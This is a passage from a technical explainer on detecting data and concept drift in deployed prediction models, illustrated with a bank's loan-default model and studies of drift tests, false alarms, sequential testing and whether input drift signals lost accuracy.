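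Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the model's average loss, which they call its risk. This can be the error rate or the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). Their test raises an alarm when

L > U + ε.

U is an upper confidence bound on the loss on a holdout sample of the original data, L is a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment, and ε is the increase the user will tolerate. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising an alarm while the loss stays within the tolerance is below a chosen level, such as 5%, however often the bank checks. A control chart lacks this guarantee because it eventually raises a false alarm.

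In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas altered handwritten digits and set a tolerance of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Motion blur and zigzag lines did not consistently trigger the alarm. Moving the digit within the image did, although to a person this looks like the least damaging change.

The test can be slow because it averages the loss over the whole period since deployment. If a model performs normally for 100 weeks and its loss then rises by twice the tolerance, another 100 weeks must pass before the average exceeds the tolerance. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and respond to the first that rejects. The guarantee then becomes a minimum average run length, which is the expected time before a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another sequential method to the same problem and shows that the expected delay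 is shorter for larger increases in loss.

The bank would also have to choose its tolerance carefully. With default rates of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2% in the five income bands and correct predictions, its Brier score is 0.056. If all five rates doubled while the predictions stayed the same, the score would rise to 0.107, which barely exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. A relative tolerance, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow, would suit this case better.

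A higher loss doesn't always mean the model has become worse. If the applicants' incomes fell as much as they rose this week, more of them would be in the riskier bands, where outcomes are less certain. The Brier score would then increase to 0.059 even though every predicted probability was still right.

### Charting the score vector

The score vector avoids this problem by comparing each outcome with its own prediction. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. At that maximum, the gradient of the log-likelihood, summed over the training data, is zero. The score vector is one observation's contribution to this gradient, with one entry for each parameter. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020) proposed charting the average score vector in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*.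 If P(Y|X) changes, different parameters would fit better, and the average moves away from zero.

For logistic regression, a common type of default model, the score vector is

s = (y − p) · x,

where y is the outcome, p the predicted probability and x the list of inputs, with a constant 1 for the intercept. A loan with a predicted risk of 5% contributes 0.95 to the intercept's entry if it defaults and −0.05 if the borrower repays. These contributions average zero if 5% of such loans default, and 0.03 if 8% do.

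The score vector can reveal changes that an error rate misses. Suppose income stopped predicting default and all five bands defaulted at 6%. A rule that expects repayment whenever the predicted risk is below 50% would be wrong for 6% of loans, as before. The intercept's entry would still average zero, but with the bands numbered from −2 to 2, the entry for income would average 0.04, because low earners now default less often than predicted and high earners more often.

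The chart smooths the score vectors with a multivariate version of the EWMA, again with weight λ, and then combines the entries of the smoothed vector z_t into one number,

T² = (z_t − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z_t − s̄),

where s̄ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the score vectors in stable past data. T² measures how far the smoothed vector is from normal, allowing for the variance of each entry and the correlations between them. The alarm sounds when T² exceeds its control limit.

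Zhang, Bui and Apley tested the score chart on 196,587 credit card customers, of whom 1.8% defaulted within nine months of opening an account. They trained a model on data from 2003 to 2005, set the chart's limits using 2006 data and monitored the model from January 2007 to August 2008. The score chart signalled consistently from about March 2007. A chart of classification errors did so from about January 2008, ten months later and after the stock market had begun to fall. Both dates include the wait for outcomes to become available.

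Separate charts for each parameter helped explain the alarm. The intercept had drifted upwards, meaning customers with the same inputs had become more likely to default. The charts also indicated that an older internal credit score should now have less weight in the model.

The ten-month lead comes from a single crisis. Classification error is also a crude measure, because it treats all predicted risks above a cut-off alike. The control limits are uncertain too, because with λ = 0.001 the moving average covers about a week of customers, so 2006 provided only around 50 separate weeks for setting them. T² can also rise when only the inputs change, because this affects the variance of the score vectors. The charts for individual parameters are less prone to this problem.

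### Bootstrapped limits for the score chart

The original method splits the stable data in two, fits the model to one part and takes the control limit from the other. In *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, Wu and Apley use all the data for both purposes:

1. Draw a sample of the same size from the training data, with replacement, and refit the model to it. This leaves out about 37% of the observations.
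2. Calculate score vectors for the observations left out, which stand in for future data.
3. Draw many artificial streams from these score vectors and calculate T² at each step.
4. Repeat the whole process with new samples. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, set the limit at each step to the value that 0.1% of the simulated T² values exceed.

Refitting accounts for uncertainty in the model's parameters, and the artificial streams account for noise in future data. But the simulated values vary too much, because the observations left out are a small group whose average also varies by chance. The method corrects for this by scaling the simulated averages down. With 2,000 training cases and λ = 0.01, the excess variance given by its formula is about 25% in the long run.

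In a simulation with those settings and no drift, the new limits kept the false alarm rate near its target of 0.1% per observation. The original limits produced a rate above 6%. In a typical run with a change after 200 observations, the chart signalled at observation 258.

The target rate applies to every observation, so at a bank that receives 500 loan outcomes a week, T² would still exceed the limit once every two weeks on average, although these points tend to cluster. The bank would need a much lower target rate. Wu and Apley also note that the method doesn't directly suit random forests or boosted trees, which lack the fixed parameters that a gradient requires.

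### Charting whether probabilities match outcomes

A calibration chart works with any model that outputs probabilities, because it uses only the predictions and the outcomes. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, base theirs on the CUSUM. They describe a loss of calibration by replacing the prediction p with

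g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

Here δ multiplies the odds of the event, and γ makes the predictions more or less extreme. If both are 1, the predictions don't change. The user chooses the departure that matters most, for example a doubling of the odds (δ = 2, γ = 1). For each outcome, the chart calculates W, the log of the ratio of that outcome's probability under g(p) to its probability under p. It adds W to a running sum that, as in any CUSUM of this kind, never falls below zero.

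For a loan with a predicted risk of 5%, a default adds 0.644 to the sum and a repayment subtracts 0.049. If 5% of such loans default, the average change is −0.014 and the sum stays near zero. If the odds of default have doubled, so that 9.5% default, the sum grows by an average of 0.017 per loan.

The control limit changes with the predictions. At each step, the method simulates thousands of outcomes from the predicted probabilities, updates a running sum for each simulation, and sets the limit at a high quantile of these sums. It discards simulations whose sums exceed the limit before the next step. This keeps the chance of a false alarm about the same at every step, given no earlier alarm.

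This approach needs no long Phase I sample, because the model's own probabilities define what is normal. However, the simulation treats outcomes as independent. If default rates vary between ordinary weeks for economic reasons, the bank will get more alarms than calculated.

In simulations with a false alarm rate of 0.5% per step, the chart ran for an average of 205 to 234 steps before a false alarm when predictions were calibrated, close to the theoretical 200. When the odds doubled, it took an average of 37 steps to signal the change with one outcome per step and 20 with three. The simulated predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A loan with a predicted risk of 5% provides less than half as much evidence, so the bank would need more loans to detect the same change.

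Franck and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish vehicles from animals without showing it any birds or planes. Birds and planes began to appear at image 3,501, and the chart signalled at image 3,533. They tried four versions of the chart, each designed to detect a different departure from calibration, and two did not detect the problem. A bank that is unsure how its predictions might fail would have to run several charts and allow for the extra false alarms.

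### Naming the inputs behind a change in loss

TRIPODD, the method that Panda and colleagues propose, tests for a change in the model's loss and identifies the inputs involved. It first measures how much each input reduces the loss. For example, to measure the effect of income, it calculates the loss with some set of other inputs, adds income to the set, and calculates the loss again. It replaces inputs outside the set with zero. It repeats this for many sets, because income may be useful only together with another input, such as debt.

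TRIPODD then compares these reductions in a reference window and a new one. The test statistic for an input is the largest difference over all the sets, multiplied by the number of cases. To find the threshold, the method mixes the two windows, splits them at random 100 times and recalculates the statistic each time, with a correction for the number of inputs. It raises an alarm if any input's statistic exceeds its threshold, and lists every input for which this happens.

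On eight artificial datasets with known drift dates, TRIPODD found every drift in seven and 80% in the eighth. Its precision was lower in some cases, and on one dataset only 40% of its alarms were correct. In a separate test, the outcome first depended on a combination of two inputs and later on only one of them. TRIPODD identified the right inputs, while Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each input found none.

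On real data, Panda and colleagues retrained the model after each alarm and measured its average accuracy. TRIPODD reached 77.6% on the electricity data, compared with 74.7% for KSWIN. KSWIN did better on the airline data, with 59.7% compared with 57.2% for TRIPODD. They give no accuracy for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests that signalled in every window, so it is unclear whether retraining after each of those alarms would have made the predictions better or worse.

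An alarm from TRIPODD doesn't necessarily mean that predictions have become worse. The test responds to a change in either direction, and an input's contribution can change while the total loss stays the same. The test can also miss a joint change in several inputs if none of them exceeds its own threshold.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

All these methods need outcomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can use outcomes that arrive late, but an alarm at the bank would then concern loans granted a year earlier.

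Defaults become visible before full repayment records do, which shortens the wait a little. Zhang, Bui and Apley entered each default on the day it occurred and each non-default nine months after the account opened. When lending grows, this can make the default rate look too high for a while, because defaults from the newer, larger groups of accounts enter the chart before the good accounts from the same groups.

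Another reply is to obtain outcomes for a small sample. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true outcomes with many that a second model predicts. Suppose a fraud detector has an error rate of 8% on 10,000 card payments when judged against the second model's predictions. Investigators then check 200 other payments chosen at random. On these, the detector's error rate is 9% when judged against the second model's predictions but 12% when judged against the true outcomes. Adding this difference of 3 percentage points to the original 8% gives a corrected estimate of 11%.

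The estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, although a good one makes it more precise. The alarm rule is the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's, with a similar limit on the probability of a false alarm. But the cases with true outcomes must be a random sample of current data. Investigators can check a card payment within days, but nobody can find out early whether a new loan will default. The applicants who receive loans are also not a random sample of all applicants. A bank could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally reject to see whether they repay, but this would lead to some extra defaults, and the bank would still have to wait a year for the outcomes.

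Some methods need no outcomes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues describe one that Amoukou and colleagues proposed in 2024. It fills in the missing outcomes with the deployed model's predictions. Its guarantee against false alarms depends on hard-to-check assumptions about the model's calibration, and methods of this kind typically need many cases.

The loan example shows why calibration matters. If a predicted default probability p is correct, the expected Brier score for that loan is p(1 − p), which the bank can calculate on the day of the application. The average for this week's applicants is 0.052, slightly better than the reference sample's 0.056. That estimate is right if the default rate in each income band has not changed. If every rate had doubled, the true score would be 0.100, but the bank's estimate would still be 0.052.

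## How often the tests raise false alarms

A bank that compares inputs doesn't have to wait for outcomes, but the comparison only helps if analysts still act on the alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, warns that engineers who receive frequent alerts start to ignore them or switch them off. Useless alarms have three main causes. In large samples, a significance test detects changes that are too small to matter. These alarms aren't strictly false, but they waste just as much time. In small samples, chance inflates the KL divergence and the PSI. And a monitor that makes many checks will eventually raise an alarm by chance.

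### Trivial changes in large samples

With 100,000 records in both the reference sample and the current window, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level when D exceeds 0.0061. For a normally distributed input, a shift of about 0.015 standard deviations produces a D that large. A lender with that many applications would get an alarm if everyone's income rose by about 0.9%. With a million records on each side, a shift of 0.005 standard deviations would be enough.

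Evidently AI, which sells monitoring software and publishes an open-source version, demonstrated the effect in *Which test is the best?* (2022). It took three numerical features from public datasets, drew two samples of equal size from each, and raised every value in one sample by 0.5% of the feature's average. It repeated this 100 times at each sample size, from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and compared five measures: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the PSI, KL divergence, the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the Wasserstein distance in standard deviations.

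The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flagged the 0.5% change once the samples exceeded about 100,000 records. The PSI missed it at every sample size, and KL and Jensen-Shannon were similarly insensitive. At 100,000 records, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flagged a shift of 1%, while the PSI flagged only shifts above 10%. When the shift affected a fifth of the records, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flagged shifts of 5% or more, and the PSI had a chance of detecting the shift only when it reached 100% of the average.

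These results reflect the choice of thresholds more than the measures themselves. Evidently AI used a 5% significance level for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test but a fixed cut-off of 0.1 for the PSI. With ten bins and 100,000 records in each sample, a PSI threshold of about 0.0003 would give a 5% false alarm rate, and the PSI would then also flag very small changes.

Evidently AI recommends the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for datasets of fewer than about 1,000 records, and suggests taking a random sample from larger ones first. With 1,000 records on each side, the critical value rises to 0.061, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations. Sampling therefore sets a tolerance indirectly, but it discards data that could have measured the change more precisely, and a change close to the threshold will trigger an alarm with some random samples and not others.

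### Inflated divergences in small samples

KL divergence and the PSI, by contrast, can raise false alarms when batches are small. With ten bins, a large reference sample and a batch of 50 cases, the earlier formula, (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m), gives an expected PSI of 0.18 without drift, well above the credit industry's cut-off of 0.10. The expected KL divergence is about 0.09.

The KL divergence between two populations does not depend on sample size, but an estimate of it from samples does. A histogram of 50 cases only roughly estimates the population's histogram, and random errors in either direction increase the divergence. Evidently AI states that sample size does not affect the value because the calculation compares histograms, but the experiment could hardly have revealed the effect because its smallest samples had 1,000 records. With samples of that size and ten bins, chance would produce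 an average PSI of only 0.018.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million portfolios without drift for each of several sizes and counted how often the PSI reached 0.25, the level at which a lender might rebuild its model. With ten categories, this happened in 24% of portfolios of 50 borrowers, 0.9% of those with 100 and almost none with 200. With five categories, it happened in 2.3% of portfolios of 50. Potgieter and colleagues cite the annual reports of three South African banking groups to show that some real portfolios have fewer than 100 borrowers.

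A calibrated threshold removes most of this problem. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, tested calibrated thresholds at the 5% level on two samples of 200. The false alarm rate was up to 6.1% for the PSI and 7.1% for KL divergence, compared with about 4.3% for Jensen-Shannon. They recommend at least 400 cases in each sample. However, their simulations may not match the usual two-sample setting. For two samples of 500 in ten bins, they report an average PSI of 0.018, half of what the formula gives when both samples contribute noise.

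### Many inputs and many weeks

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on unchanged data. If the bank tests 30 independent inputs, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so the bank would receive at least one in 79% of weeks.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 30 inputs, a test raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.05/30, or about 0.17%. The probability of any false alarm in a week is then at most 5%, whether or not the inputs are related. With 50,000 reference applications and 2,000 new ones, the critical value of D rises from 0.031 to 0.043, so the running example's D of 0.06 would still raise an alarm. But the chance of detecting a smaller true gap of 0.04 falls from about 80% to about 40%. If the inputs are strongly related, as income and loan amount may be, the correction is stricter than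 necessary.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict when several inputs have changed. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k a limit of k × 0.05/30. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that input and every input ranked above it. In this invented example, the other 25 p-values are all above 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
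|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0036 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.0048 | 0.0017 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | 0.0064 | 0.0017 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0017 | 0.0083 |

Uncorrected tests would flag all five inputs, and Bonferroni only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first four, including the input at rank 2, even though its p-value is above the limit for that rank. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, and for independent inputs the procedure keeps it at or below 5%. If no input has changed, every flag is false, so the chance of raising any alarm is also 5%, much as with Bonferroni. The procedure is most useful after a broad change, when the bank wants a fuller list of the inputs involved.

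Both corrections apply only to a single week, so the bank would still have a false alarm every 20 weeks on average. To reduce that to one a year, it could lower the significance level for each input to 0.064%, which raises the critical D only from 0.043 to 0.046. Adding tests raises the critical value only slightly because it grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of tests.

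eBay had a similar problem with its A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a page. The platform runs hundreds of experiments a day and has to check that its 100 traffic buckets are of equal size. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, compared several checks on 306 real cases with no anomaly. A chi-square test raised 31 false alarms, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test one and a PSI test none.

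The PSI's result is mainly due to its threshold. In samples this large, the PSI and chi-square statistics are almost equal, but the PSI test treats the intended equal shares as if they came from a second sample, which doubles its critical value. The stricter threshold did little harm because each experiment had at least half a million users. When Nie and colleagues added small imbalances to 33 other cases, the test detected 32 of them.

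### A simulated month of monitoring

Singh measured how small batches and multiple inputs together affect false alarms. The data came from Adult Income, a public dataset with about 30,000 usable records and 14 features. Singh drew a daily batch from it for 30 days without adding any drift, and repeated this with five random seeds. The PSI was calculated with ten bins and a cut-off of 0.2. The predicted values in the table come from the PSI's chi-square distribution and assume 14 independent inputs, each with ten bins.

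| Batch size | Days with a PSI alarm | Predicted days | Days with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | less than 0.01 | 0.2 |

The prediction fits at a batch size of 50, but at 100 it gives 7 alarm days instead of 29. The chi-square distribution is somewhat inaccurate in small samples. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, batches of 100 reached a PSI of 0.25 about three times as often as the chi-square distribution predicts. But tripling the predicted rate for each of Singh's inputs would still give only about 16 alarm days.

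Empty bins may account for much of the rest. The data include categorical features, and a rare category can easily be missing from a batch of 100. The PSI then depends on the value the software substitutes for the empty share. Singh concludes that the PSI is suitable for batches of more than about 200 cases, but that figure depends on the features, the bins and the software. Based on the chi-square distribution, a bank that tests 30 inputs with ten bins each and a cut-off of 0.10 needs about 270 applications a week to keep false alarms to one week in 20. The bank with 2,000 applications a week is well above that, but a single branch might not be.

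The Kolmogorov-Smirnov results are weak evidence about the effect of correcting for multiple tests. Singh reports identical figures with and without the Bonferroni correction at all ten batch sizes. Without it, 14 independent tests at the 5% level should raise an alarm on about 15 of 30 days, but Singh reports fewer than one. The software may have applied the correction in both cases. Singh used the alibi-detect library, and Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks*, the documentation for its Kolmogorov-Smirnov detector, lists Bonferroni as the default. Tied values in the categorical features would reduce the number of alarms further. Singh also gives the corrected level for 14 features as about 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036.

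### Records that are not independent

Related records can cause false alarms even when the bank tests only one input once. Suppose a faulty feed sends every application twice. A window of 2,000 applications then has only 1,000 independent incomes, so chance gaps are larger than the test assumes. If the bank uses a critical value of 0.031 instead of the correct 0.043, its false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 30%. Several loans to the same customer, or repeated transactions on one card, have a similar but weaker effect.

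A common approximation of the effective sample size for records in a sequence is the number of records multiplied by (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring records. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applied this formula to Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on 18,705 sequences of text from language models. The median correlation was only 0.06, which makes the effective sample size 11% smaller than the number of records, but about 16% of the sequences had a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction.

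The paper treats this only as a loss of power and argues that the false alarm rate remains correct because the test is distribution-free, but a distribution-free test still requires independent records. *Goodness-of-Fit tests with Dependent Observations* (2011) simulated dependent data and found that the test statistic no longer followed its usual distribution. In *Instability and Information* (2015), pairs of correlated series from the same model gave p-values that were too low. Keeping only every nth record helped slowly as n increased, and for any fixed n the p-values fell as the samples grew.

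The simplest remedy for the bank is to keep one record per customer in each window. For sequences, a block bootstrap estimates the threshold by resampling whole runs of neighbouring records, which preserves the dependence within each run. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) applies this method to the one-sample test. In its simulations, 100 to 200 records seemed to be enough when dependence was weak, but stronger dependence required more, especially when it was positive.

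### Requiring a minimum change

To avoid alarms about trivial changes, the bank can require a difference to be both statistically significant and larger than some minimum. The significance test prevents most false alarms in small windows, and the minimum screens out trivial changes in large ones. The rule is less reliable when the true difference is near the minimum, because the observed D includes chance variation. If the minimum is 0.03 and the true D is exactly 0.03, the rule will still raise an alarm about half the time in large windows.

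Amazon's commercial monitoring service, SageMaker Model Monitor, uses one test to consider both the size of a drift and its statistical significance. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) explains that an earlier system handled so much data that it could just compare the distance between two distributions with a threshold, ε. The newer service also had to work for customers with little data, so it tests how likely the new data would be if they came from a distribution within ε of the reference. It raises an alarm only when there is evidence that the true distance is greater than ε. Potgieter and colleagues' tolerance for binned shares follows the same principle.

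A confidence interval shows how such a test could work for D. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) give a 95% interval that extends on either side of the observed D by

√(ln 80/(2n)) + √(ln 80/(2m)).

For the bank this is 0.040, so a D of 0.06 gives an interval from 0.02 to 0.10. The incomes have changed, but the true D could still be below a tolerance of 0.03. The next table shows the smallest observed D that raises an alarm for one input, with a reference sample of 50,000.

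| Applications in the window | Significance at 5% | Significance and D of at least 0.03 | Evidence that the true D exceeds 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.141 |
| 2,000 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.070 |
| 20,000 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| 200,000 | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 |

The interval is conservative, so a more exact test would have somewhat lower thresholds in the last column. As both samples grew, those thresholds would still approach the tolerance, whereas the threshold for significance alone would approach zero.

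Nigenda and colleagues call their test a variant of Kolmogorov-Smirnov, but like Tonguz and Taschin, they define distance as the largest difference between individual shares. For the bank's income bands, that distance is 0.04. AWS's description of the service's settings, *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)*, shows a comparison threshold of 0.1, so this week's incomes would not raise an alarm. Finer bins make that threshold harder to reach. With 20 equal bins, one bin's share would have to grow from 5% to 15%. AWS still runs the service for existing customers but plans no new features.

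### Tests that allow constant checking

A team that wants to catch a fault quickly may repeat a test as each new record arrives. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a single use will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated indefinitely, even when the model is perfectly stable.

Developers at Netflix release new software to a small group of users and compare it with the old version. Lindon and colleagues found that these developers often repeated tests that were valid only if run once. To measure the effect, Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of data streams, with both streams in a pair drawn from the same distribution. They tested each pair at the 5% level every time both streams gained a value, up to 5,000 values per stream. The ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised a false alarm for 64 of the 100 pairs.

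A sequential version of the test raised none. It comes from *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) and uses wider confidence bands that hold at every sample size simultaneously, like Podkopaev and Ramdas's bound on the loss. For a sample of n values, the form that Lindon and colleagues use has a margin of

0.85 · √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 · ln(1612/α))/n),

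where α is the permitted error probability and e is the base of natural logarithms. The test rejects when D exceeds the sum of the two samples' margins, with α set to 2.5% for each. For the bank's 50,000 and 2,000 applications, the sum is 0.076, compared with 0.031 for a single Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. A D of 0.06 would therefore not raise an alarm in the first week. If new applications kept arriving with the same D, the combined data would cross the threshold after about 3,600 applications, in the second week.

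At Netflix, data arrive much faster. When a faulty release prevented some users from playing videos, the sequential test detected the problem in about 11 seconds. The previous approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. Developers can also stop a test once the upper end of the confidence interval falls below a tolerance and conclude that any difference is too small to matter.

Other sequential methods use an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against "no change". It starts at 1 and is multiplied by a new factor after each observation. If nothing has changed, the factor averages at most 1, and the probability that the e-process ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. *Who Drifted* (2026) used an e-process to monitor language models that grade other models' answers. The e-process raised false alarms on about 3% of streams without drift. A repeated z-test, a standard test for a difference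 in means, did so on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from the other.

This protection can delay detection. In *What Changed?* (2026), an e-process raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect real changes. Farran's monitor, which checks whether predicted probabilities match outcomes, was much slower when drift was confined to part of the data. The e-process's guarantee also ends with each alarm, because the monitor then restarts with new reference data. To limit the probability of a false alarm to 5% for as long as the monitor is in use, the team has to divide the 5% among the periods between restarts, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the next, and so on.

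Sequential tests can still flag ordinary variation between weeks. Netflix compares two randomly chosen groups at the same time, so a holiday affects both. The bank compares this week with the past, and a sequential test will eventually flag any lasting difference, however small. The bank can allow for small differences by raising an alarm only when the lower end of the sequential interval for D exceeds, say, 0.03. If D stayed at 0.06, that would take about 27,500 applications, or 14 weeks.

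## Whether a drift in the inputs means a loss of accuracy

A bank that waits a year to learn whether borrowers default can test immediately whether its applicants have changed, but not whether its predictions have become less accurate. An alarm on the inputs would be a good substitute for the missing outcomes if input changes and accuracy losses usually occurred together. Theory sets some limits on how far the two can diverge, and studies of X-ray models, a hospital risk score, sales forecasts and fraud detectors give an idea of how often they do.

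### How much the loss can change when only the inputs change

Suppose that P(Y|X) is fixed and the bank keeps the same model. Applicants with inputs x then have the same average loss r(x) as before, and only their share of all applicants changes, from q(x) to p(x). The overall average loss changes by

Σ (p(x) − q(x)) · r(x).

If every loss lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when r is 1 for the groups that have grown and 0 for those that have shrunk. It then equals the total variation distance between the two input distributions, so the average loss can't change by more than that distance.

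The total variation for the bank's income bands is 0.06. If only income has shifted, and the other inputs have kept their relation to it, the average loss can have risen by at most six percentage points. The real change should be much smaller because losses differ little between bands. If the predicted probabilities are correct, the expected Brier score is 0.090 in the lowest band and 0.020 in the highest. This difference of 0.070 reduces the limit to 0.06 × 0.070, or about 0.004. The Brier score improves by 0.0035.

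This limit does not apply to log loss, which has no maximum, to precision, which is a ratio of two counts that can both change, or to the AUROC, which compares pairs of cases. The limit also depends on the total variation of all 30 inputs jointly, and 2,000 applications are too few to estimate it.

The bank can avoid that last problem by using the predicted default probability, since the loss on a loan depends only on the prediction and the outcome. If loans with a given predicted probability still default at their old rate, the average loss can't change by more than the total variation between the old and new distributions of predictions, which the bank can estimate from a histogram. The bank still needs outcomes to confirm that the old default rates hold.

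### The part of the divergence that needs outcomes

KL divergence makes it possible to separate what an input test can detect from what it can't. Each joint probability is P(X) times P(Y|X), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

KL of inputs and outcome together = KL of the inputs + average KL of the outcome given the inputs,

where the average runs over the current inputs. The bank's shift in incomes contributes 0.010 nats to the first part. If the default rate in every income band had also doubled, the second part would be 0.024 nats. No comparison of incomes could detect it, although it is the larger of the two.

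The second part is also the one that measures damage to the predictions. If the model's probabilities were right before the change, its average log loss is now 0.024 nats per loan higher than that of a model with the new default rates. *What Changed?* proposes a monitor that uses a similar split, based on Jensen-Shannon divergence. One of the monitor's statistics measures the change in the inputs, and the other has a true value of zero if only the inputs have changed.

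Testing inputs one at a time can miss even the first part. Suppose that income and debt are both rescaled to standard normal distributions. In the reference sample their correlation is 0.8, so people with large debts usually have high incomes. In the current window it is −0.8, and people with large debts usually have low incomes. Each input has the same distribution as before, so D and the PSI are zero for both. For two such inputs whose correlation ρ changes sign, the joint KL divergence is

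2ρ²/(1 − ρ²) = 1.28/0.36 = 3.56 nats,

about 350 times the divergence of the bank's incomes. The total variation is 0.59, so the average loss could change by up to 59 percentage points with P(Y|X) fixed.

A test on the model's output might still detect this change. The standard deviation of debt minus income triples, from 0.63 to 1.90. If the predicted risk rises with that difference, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the predictions would give a D of 0.24, far above the bank's critical value of 0.031.

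The four possible combinations look like this for the bank:

| | Accuracy held | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Incomes rise, and each band defaults at its old rate | Many applicants come from a group that was rare in training |
| No alarm | Applicants and their default rates stay the same | Default rates double in every income band |

### An alarm while accuracy holds

With large samples, drift tests are often significant even when a model's accuracy hardly changes. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) monitored three models that forecast retail sales in March 2022. Every day they compared the predictions and up to six input features with the training data, and a week later they checked the forecasts against actual sales. All the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests were highly significant, but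 the forecast errors hardly changed.

The smallest dataset had about 332,000 combinations of product and location, which gives a critical value of 0.0033, and the largest had 13.5 million, which gives 0.0005. On 20 March one model's predictions had a D of 0.065 compared with training, almost the same as the D for the bank's incomes. Eck and colleagues judged that the model's D had no operational meaning.

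They also calculated the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the sum of √(pq) over the bins, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. It varied much less from day to day than D did, and they found it a useful confirmation that the distributions had kept their shape. However, the coefficient stays near 1 for any small change (it is 0.997 for the bank's income bands), so a steady value is weak evidence about whether a change matters.

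The study covers less than four weeks for each model, and about one week for two of them. Eck and colleagues had hoped to find a statistic that gives early warning of worse forecasts, but no forecasts got worse. The results therefore show that significant drift can be harmless, but not whether the same tests would have responded before a decline in accuracy.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a model for detecting 14 findings in chest X-rays, using 239,235 images taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They condensed each image into 512 numbers, combined these with the model's outputs, and compared samples using the multivariate maximum mean discrepancy test. They did not try the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

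To follow the pandemic, the test repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and, after a delay, the end of the first wave, but the model's AUROC barely changed.

That stable AUROC does not rule out a loss of accuracy. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC did not measure whether the model missed the new disease. An average can also hide changes in its components. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of images from one hospital site, the measures averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%, but the results for some individual findings changed more.

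Detection depended heavily on sample size. In one experiment, images of men replaced a growing part of the new sample. With 4,000 images in each sample, the p-value fell below 5% once 40% had been replaced. With 500 images, it never fell below 10%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Sensitivity also varied between patient groups. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but with patients over 65 it took 30%. Part of the difference comes from how common each group was to begin with. Only 6% of patients were in the younger group, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, and the 30% replacement raised that to 73%. This can't be the whole explanation, because a shift toward inpatients, the most common type of patient, was easier to detect than a shift toward outpatients.

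### Why one might monitor harmless changes

Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor a model's inputs as well as its performance. Their argument holds even if an input alarm doesn't predict a loss of accuracy. If outcomes are expensive to collect, for example, a hospital can use an alarm to decide when to pay radiologists to label a new batch of images.

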